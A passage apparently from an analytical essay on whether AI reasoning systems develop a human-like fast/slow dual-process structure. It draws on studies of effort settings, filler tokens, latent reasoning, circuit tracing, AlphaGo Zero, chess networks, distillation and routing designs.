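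The researchers therefore also stopped every run at 512 tokens. Lower effort still led by 2.8 to 19 points, but most of the advantage came from questions that only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small, went in both directions and could have been due to chance. High effort could still give more accurate answers when the researchers let it finish.

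The effort settings affect the wording of the reasoning. A classifier could identify the setting from the first 64 tokens about 70 per cent of the time, and lower-effort reasoning contained more digits and fewer mentions of alternative strategies. But there is little sign that these differences improved the early answers. This fits the earlier comparison of effort settings with Evans and Stanovich's modes, which vary within one type of thinking.

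Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer raised its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on one test. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on the questions that the model did not finish with or without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning itself a little. By 2,048 tokens, the benefit was uncertain. Another prompt, which announced a token limit, shortened the reasoning by 12 to 17 per cent but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same length.

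Carlon and colleagues also measured how answers improve as reasoning continues. On one test, Qwen3-14B got 50.4 per cent right with no reasoning, 60.0 per cent after 512 tokens, 70.8 per cent after 2,048 and 76.6 per cent after 8,192. Dewey proposed asking whether extra mental resources switch on suddenly or build up gradually. The rise here looks gradual, but the scores are averages over 500 questions, and the model might jump to the right answer at a different point on each one.

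### Extra computation without words

When a model uses a chain of thought, it does more computation, each step can depend on the last, and the steps are in words. Some experiments separate these three features.

One method is to put meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that the models of the time gained nothing from this. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large models did benefit, although nobody had trained them to use filler. One test question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80).

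| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in the name of a city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally, and scrambled sequences helped less. The gains levelled off and then shrank as the filler got very long. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

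Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, reported gains in smaller models too, up to 12.4 percentage points in one with 1.7 billion parameters. That is the best result from many combinations of filler type and length, so a typical gain would be smaller. In most cases, accuracy collapsed when they added more than about a thousand filler tokens.

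Brauer and colleagues read the models' internal activity at each filler dot. In the tasks with two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, it had usually retrieved both numbers but failed to add them. The researchers also copied the activity at the dots from one question into another, which showed that the model used the information held there. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time.

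However, filler does not produce step-by-step reasoning. In a standard language model, the result of a forward pass returns to the bottom of the network only as the next token. The model can therefore use a written "74" in further steps, while a dot gives it no result to build on. Filler lets the model do more work in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent steps. Brauer and colleagues' recordings of model activity on the equations fit this explanation. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an ordinary single pass, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

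Latent reasoning lets a model take steps that depend on earlier ones without writing them out. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how developers train a model to replace a written step with a single internal token. In one version, from Hao and colleagues in 2024, the model generates that token from its own internal state, so it can pass on an intermediate result without putting it into words. The experimental model discussed earlier, which repeats an internal computation before each word, works similarly. According to *When Shallow Wins* (2026), researchers still lack a good way to measure how much reasoning such models do internally.

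| Process | More computation than a one-token answer | Longer sequence of dependent steps | Steps in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | no | no | no |
| Filler tokens | yes | no | no |
| Latent reasoning | yes | yes | no |
| Chain of thought | yes | yes | yes |

A model can also learn to solve a problem without writing out the steps it once needed. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves this for parity, the problem of deciding whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. During training, the developers gradually remove the written steps until the model works out the answer internally, which takes less time. The problem moves from slow processing to fast, as a sum does when a person practises it, so the boundary between the two depends on training as well as on the problem.

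These results count against Samuels's dual-cluster thesis as a general claim about machines. Slowness, readable steps and steps that depend on earlier ones occur together in today's reasoning models largely because developers train them to think in text. The results are less damaging to the definition of Type 2 processing, which requires working memory but not words. People can deliberate without words, for example by picturing how to fit a sofa through a door. A latent reasoner that stores intermediate results and explores hypothetical cases could satisfy the definition without writing anything.

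Herd's worry about reasoning that a reviewer cannot read applies to both filler tokens and latent reasoning. Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values 82 to 94 per cent of the time by reading the models' internal activity, but the tasks were simple and the researchers knew what kind of value to expect.

### Tests for separate mechanisms

Looking inside a model does not help show whether it has two systems if the method of analysis guarantees two. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) scored internal features by how often they were active on multi-step reasoning problems compared with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. It labelled the lowest-scoring third of features "System 1" and the highest-scoring third "System 2". This may be a convenient way to sort features, but it would produce both groups in any network, even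 one whose features varied smoothly between the two extremes.

A better method is to trace the circuit for each task, meaning the set of internal connections that matter most for it, and measure how much the circuits overlap. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, the overlap is 50 of 150 distinct connections, or 33 per cent. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this for five models.

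Researchers found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in language models. The arithmetic circuit stayed similar whether a sum was in figures or in words, but changed when the model had to spell the sum out instead of solving it. Models also used different connections to work out the structure of a sentence than to work out which part of a sum to do first. Human brains show a similar separation, since some people who lose most of their grammar after brain damage can still do arithmetic. Language models can evidently develop separate mechanisms without anyone designing them. However, these mechanisms divide by subject, and the researchers tested all of them on the first token of the answer, so neither circuit corresponds to slow thinking.

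The most direct comparison of quick and extended answers comes from Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*. They used the same tracing technique on Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Qwen3-8B was also one of Kisako and colleagues' five models. They found no attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, that the model used only for thinking. The circuits for the two modes largely overlapped, and the model used many more heads with thinking off. If it had a special system for deliberation, we would expect it to use extra heads with thinking on.

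Park and colleagues then disabled between 5 and 10 of the heads that were active only with thinking off. If these heads belonged to a separate system for quick answers, quick answers should have become clearly worse. Accuracy rose on four of five tests and fell on one. Some changes were tiny. On a competition with 30 problems, a rise from 30.0 to 36.6 per cent means two more correct answers. The researchers did not report the effect on answers with thinking on, so this is not a full test for a double dissociation.

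Models often still deliberate with thinking turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote 11,394 tokens per problem on that competition with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting in such models as "a softened form of thinking". Park and colleagues were therefore comparing more deliberation with less, so we would expect the two circuits to overlap. They also traced the circuits from the opening words of responses, so they could have missed parts that matter only late in a long chain of reasoning.

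Models' errors give some further evidence that thinking and non-thinking modes share processing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how far three Claude models and Qwen3 32B trusted different sources, with thinking on and off. All four models had trouble telling specious numbers from plausible ones in both modes. If thinking were a second system that checked the first, it should have caught at least some of these mistakes, though it could have missed them if it lacked the relevant knowledge.

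These findings are moderate evidence against structural transfer in current reasoning models. Quick and extended answers mostly seem to use the same parts, but extended answers use them for longer. The lack of special parts for thinking does not by itself make models different from people. If Evans is right that the brain assembles Type 2 systems for one problem and then disbands them, a brain scan would not find a permanent deliberation system either. The remaining difference between the two types of human thinking would be in how the parts work together, and comparing lists of active attention heads is a poor way to detect that.

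Distilled models are the most likely place to find a separate mechanism. Park and colleagues found that distillation added many new attention heads to the circuits for maths problems, while about two-thirds of the original heads remained active. Reinforcement learning usually added only a few heads and often dropped them again. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that distillation changes a model's abilities more than reinforcement learning does.

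In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, disabling some of the new heads lowered scores on all four tests, in one case from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent. Disabling heads that the model used for trivia questions reduced all four scores to zero, so its reasoning depended partly on the new heads but even more on parts that also served simple recall. In a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, disabling the new heads improved three of the four scores.

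## Systems built with a fast and a slow part

If the convergence claim is right, engineers and training methods should produce systems with a fast part and a slow part even when they are not copying people. Game-playing programs are a good test because some of them learned without human examples, and researchers can switch off the slow part and measure how much worse the program plays.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned to play

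In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and no information except the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with two parts. One is a neural network that takes in a position and, in a single forward pass, produces a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The other is a search program that explores how the game might continue. Training repeats the following steps:

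1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that new position, and the search program adds the result to its running averages for the moves that led there.
3. The program then chooses a move, favouring the ones that most simulations tried.
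4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next round of games.

Within a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value so far + k × P / (1 + N)

P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and k controls how much the search explores. For example, if k is 1, the network gives move A a probability of 0.6, and five simulations of A have found an average value of 0.05, then A's score is 0.05 + 0.6/6 = 0.15. Move B has a probability of only 0.2, but no simulation has tried it, so its score is 0 + 0.2/1 = 0.2 and the program tries B next. If B leads to a position worth 0.5, its score rises to 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6, and the search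 will keep returning to it.

By the end, perhaps 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations have gone through B. Training then moves the network's own probability for B from 20 per cent towards 75 per cent, so that next time it will suggest B immediately. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the search's probability and p is the network's. The total is smallest when the network predicts the winner and its probabilities match the search's.

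Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. They used it to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

In their first experiment, they trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network then played against that search without doing any searching itself, and won 87 of 162 games. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games, even though consulting the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56 per cent against the original. After further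 training, networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier networks playing with it.

Training turned slow play into fast play, and the better fast play then improved the slow play further. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, relates learning to System 1 and planning to System 2, but says nobody knows how similar the human and artificial processes are.

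### Playing strength with and without search

Go and chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. Its network alone, choosing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. If the Elo formula held over such a large gap, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

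The network alone was still a strong player, rated only slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion.

The search's continued value after training is better evidence for convergence than the presence of two parts. DeepMind's researchers built the search in, but they could not decide how valuable it would still be after training. By then the network had learned from 29 million games, and if it had learned everything the search could find, switching the search off would have made no difference.

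However, the slow part can do more or less work. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates how strong KataGo, another Go program, is with different amounts of search. Without search, it plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738. With eight simulations per move, its rating is about 3,063, which would put it among the top 500 human players. Beyond 128 simulations it is superhuman, and with 512 its rating is about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. The estimates assume that rating differences between versions of the program carry over to games against people. The ratings rise in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale of simulations, with no sign of a threshold at which a different kind of play begins.

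The paper's main finding is that specially trained opponents could still beat such programs. A search that relies on the network's output can have the same weaknesses as the network.

### Chess without search

If a network can learn to predict enough of what a search would find, the slow part may eventually become unnecessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games that people had played online. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, to predict the estimates. To play, the system uses the network to score each legal move,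 about 30 in a typical position, and picks the highest-scoring one.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have done this from memory, because fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

The ratings in the next table come from a tournament between programs and are not comparable with the rating against people. AlphaZero is DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to other games, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on it. Both used 400 simulations per move when searching.

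| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | not used |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | not tested | 2,711 |

AlphaZero and Leela, the two programs that could play with or without search, each gained more than 400 points from it. Leela's network alone came close to AlphaZero with search, so a newer fast part can nearly match an older program with both parts. But Ruoss and colleagues' network was still 412 points behind its teacher, and they do not know whether a larger network would close the gap.

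The rating against people also exaggerates what the network can do alone. In winning positions, many moves got the top score, and the program sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them. Against other programs online, the network's rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest this rating was lower because programs play on in lost games where people resign, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

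A network that plays without a search program may still do something like searching inside a forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with two layers and 81.3 per cent with 16, then fell slightly with 32. More layers allow more steps in sequence, which would help with looking ahead, although the network with four layers did worse than the one with two. Leela's developers were not trying to imitate a search program, but *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of long-term planning by their network and cites another group's research into whether an earlier version looked ahead internally.

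In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) directly measured the trade-off between training and search, using about 200 AlphaZero-style models that played Hex on boards of different sizes. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. The relationship was smooth and continued until the program examined only a single position. A program trained with 100 times as much computation would therefore need to examine only one position to play as well as the original did by searching 225.

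Jones was surprised that the exchange rate between training and search was so close to even, because search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Whether more training is worthwhile depends on how often people use the program. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and search takes 0.15 units per game. Ten times as much training takes an extra 9,000 units and saves 0.14 units per game, so it reduces total compute after about 64,000 games. Longer training therefore suits a program on millions of phones, while a program built for one championship match should rely on search instead.

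Jones's best programs played perfectly on these small boards, which have far fewer possible positions than Go. On a small enough problem, a network can learn nearly everything a search would find. Search should remain useful on problems too large for this, which include most problems outside games.

### Turning slow answers into fast ones

Language model developers have tried the same kind of absorption. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Meta counted any method that writes intermediate text before the answer as System 2. They had Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, answer a set of questions several times by a slow method, and kept the consistent answers. They then trained the same model to give those answers without the intermediate text.

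| Task | Answering directly | Slow method | Directly, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering trivia despite a biased prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

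For the first two tasks, the slow method was to rephrase the question before answering. For judging replies, it was to list criteria, score the replies on each, and combine the scores. This took about 2,100 tokens, while the distilled model needed four tokens to judge replies.

Four tasks out of five is a good result for absorption, but slow thinking accounts for less of the most impressive figure in the table than it seems to. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own quick answers to the letter task, keeping only the consistent ones, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 69.5 per cent. More than half of the improvement therefore required no slow method. Filtering also mattered, because distilling the slow answers without it gave 87.5 per cent.

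The failure in mathematics is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues compare it with the human inability to do some tasks without deliberating. But the model learned from fewer than 7,500 answers, only about 57 per cent of which were correct, so better training might have done more. They note that removing the written steps gradually works better than removing them all at once, though it still does not match a full chain of thought.

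*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a few tokens of reasoning, or a few steps of latent reasoning, cannot be enough for a serial task, in which each step needs the result of the one before. This holds however developers train the model. An example is working out the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps. For sorting emails or choosing which tool to use, a single pass is generally enough and a chain of thought adds nothing. Parity, which models can learn to solve without writing the steps, is easier than it looks because a network can count the ones in parallel.

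This is a strong reason to expect future systems to need some way of thinking for longer, whatever they learn from. Running the same network repeatedly would be enough, so the proof does not require a second mechanism.

Absorbed reasoning can also generalize poorly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) compares the process to learning to drive, and reports that the more of its chain of thought a model absorbs, the less accurate it becomes on inputs from a different distribution than its training data. This fits Evans and Stanovich's view that Type 2 processing matters most on unfamiliar problems. A developer may therefore want to keep the slow method available after training a fast one.

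A developer can also have a model absorb only part of its slow thinking. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learns to skip a chosen fraction of its chain of reasoning, from none of it to all of it. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) stores the benefit of slow thinking as text. An AI coding agent reads records of 35 to 50 earlier tasks and writes 40 to 130 lines of advice, which then go into the instructions of a model with its reasoning switched off. In one set of customer service tasks, 94 per cent of the tool errors came from a single mistake, passing a made-up value to the tool that checks a customer's identity. A written warning can prevent such a mistake without any deliberation.

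### One model, two models or a router

Anthropic designed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as a single model that could give both quick and extended answers. The company reasoned that people use one brain for both quick responses and deep reflection, so reasoning should be an ability of the model rather than a separate product. Users could turn extended thinking on or off, and developers could limit the number of thinking tokens.

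Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released that April, also combined a thinking and a non-thinking mode. In July the Qwen team began training a separate model for each mode instead, saying this gave the best quality. One likely difficulty with a combined model is that the modes leak into each other. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote thousands of tokens per problem with thinking turned off.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a third arrangement. ChatGPT contained a fast model and a reasoning model, and a router selected which should answer based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed, and any explicit request to think hard. This selection was a form of metareasoning. Shortly after the release, the router stopped working for part of a day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. OpenAI described the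 separate models as temporary and planned to combine them.

Within six months, three leading developers had each tried a different design: one model, two models, and two models with a router. If capable reasoners had a strong tendency towards one structure, we would expect these designs to differ less. All three products could use more computation on some questions than on others.

The number of modes depends on what one counts. GPT-5 had two main models in ChatGPT, but developers who used the reasoning model directly could choose among four effort levels, from minimal to high. Even at one level, length varied along a continuum, and the model might write a few hundred tokens for one question and many thousands for another. Anthropic later added an adaptive option to Claude, in which the model decides whether to think and for how long. In late 2026 the leading models still have effort settings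 with several levels.

This fits the cost model, in which a mind that can easily choose its level of effort does better with many levels than with two, but it fits structural transfer poorly. Apps may offer a two-way switch mainly because people find it easier to choose between "fast" and "thinking" than to estimate how many tokens a question needs.

A router can misjudge the bat-and-ball question in the same way as a person who answers "10 cents". The question is short and looks like simple arithmetic, so a router that relies on these features will send it to the fast model. A system that can switch to longer reasoning after it starts answering has a better chance of detecting the difficulty, which may be one reason to leave the decision to the model instead of a router.

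### Designs that copy the psychology

Other researchers have copied dual-process theory on purpose. IBM researchers and their university colleagues developed SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, from the ideas in Booch and colleagues' 2020 paper. Its fast solvers answer from past experience, and its slow solvers reason about the problem. A third component, which the researchers call metacognitive, decides whether to accept the fast answer or use a slow solver. In one test, the system had to move through a grid while avoiding penalties. It mostly used the slow solver at first and shifted to the fast one as it gained experience.

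*DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to speed up research agents, which answer questions by searching the web. Such an agent has two main actions, writing a search query and choosing a page to visit, and normally reasons before each. DualSpec instead drafts the next action with a method that takes less compute. The full model then checks the draft using its confidence in that action, without first writing out its own reasoning.

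Zhong and colleagues found that the agents reasoned 1.65 to 2.95 times as long before a search as before a visit. They then tried using a method that takes less compute for one kind of decision at a time. The table shows the resulting accuracy on 103 questions for an agent that scored 63.1 per cent when the full model reasoned throughout.

| Cheaper method | Used for searches | Used for visits |
|---|---|---|
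| Small model that reasons | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| Large model that doesn't reason | 57.3% | 64.1% |

The DualSpec paper concludes that searching is System 2 behaviour and visiting is System 1 behaviour. The system therefore uses a small reasoning model for searches and a large model without reasoning for visits. It runs up to 3.28 times as fast as the original agent, with comparable accuracy.

The speed is useful and the pattern is plausible, since the agent has to invent a good query but only has to pick a page from a list. But the differences in the table amount to six to eight questions. The split into two also comes from the agent's design, which has two common actions. If it had five, Zhong and colleagues might have found five different needs for reasoning, some of them between these two.

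Similar designs assign the labels "System 1" and "System 2" differently. In *Synergy-of-Thoughts* (2024), System 2 is a larger model that is used when a smaller model's confidence is low. In *LLM2* (2024), System 1 is the language model and System 2 is a verifier that checks the model's text during generation. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025), one language model switches between direct answers and a tree search.

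| Design | "System 1" | "System 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | neural network | search program |
| Synergy-of-Thoughts | small model | large model |
| DualSpec | large model without reasoning | small model with reasoning |
| LLM2 | language model | verifier |
| Think More, Hallucinate Less | direct answer | tree search |

A large model serves as System 2 in one design and System 1 in another. Each design may be good engineering, but they have little in common beyond using extra processing for part of the work. They aren't strong evidence that AI systems naturally have the human division, because their designers started with that division and chose components to fit it. Good performance shows that a design works, but to show that two is the right number of parts, or that human psychology identified the right two, researchers would have to compare the two-part design with designs that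 use the same amount of computation but have one adjustable part or three parts.

The human analogy also places few limits on designers, who have used it to support different architectures. Anthropic cited the human brain to justify using a single model, while SOFAI's designers defended separate solvers by appealing to human psychology.

### Why engineers keep building two parts

Copying from psychology cannot explain every two-part design. Ruoss and colleagues recount that early research on computer chess, beginning with Alan Turing's, combined explicit search with rules of thumb for judging positions. Turing died in 1954, long before Stanovich coined the terms System 1 and System 2. But he could have been modelling the way he played chess himself, and the same doubt applies to wnewman's argument from chess programs.

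Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero make a more informative comparison. Anthony and colleagues write that dual-process theory motivated their expert iteration algorithm. Silver and colleagues present AlphaGo Zero's algorithm as a form of policy iteration, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it. Anthony and colleagues therefore reached the method with the help of psychology, while Silver and colleagues could explain and justify it without any. The first version of expert iteration appeared after DeepMind had submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper came out. The two groups were still not fully independent, because both built on the original AlphaGo and on the same earlier work on tree search.

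They shared an engineering problem. Go has far too many possible continuations to examine them all, so a program needs quick judgements about which moves to search, and the search can find mistakes in those judgements. The same problem arises wherever possibilities multiply and a program can check them, as in planning a delivery route or proving a theorem. The systems built so far support the convergence claim fairly well for problems of this kind, but less well for problems such as judging a character's motives in a novel, where there are no exact rules for looking ahead.

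Price and delay can explain many of the commercial designs without Kahneman's theory of human thinking. Roitman estimates that a large language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a specialised fast model. Suppose a company has 100 emails to classify, and a fast model costs 1 unit per email while a language model costs 100. If the fast model handles 90 emails confidently and passes on the other 10, the total is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 units, compared with 10,000 for sending everything to the language model.

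Such designs are relevant to the convergence claim even if they are only meant to save money, because people and machines both have limited computation, and in the cost model, saving it is the reason for having two systems at all. But prices are local and temporary, which weakens the commercial evidence. A company may offer a fast mode because it has too few processors this year to serve its free users, which doesn't show what a future reasoner would need.

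Even a system with both parts may divide the work differently from a person. Go players learn early to read ladders, long sequences of moves that can run across the board. Each move forces the next, so a beginner can follow a ladder one stone at a time. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in its training, after it had learned more sophisticated ideas. At least early in training, its search probably spread its simulations over too many other moves to follow one line that far.
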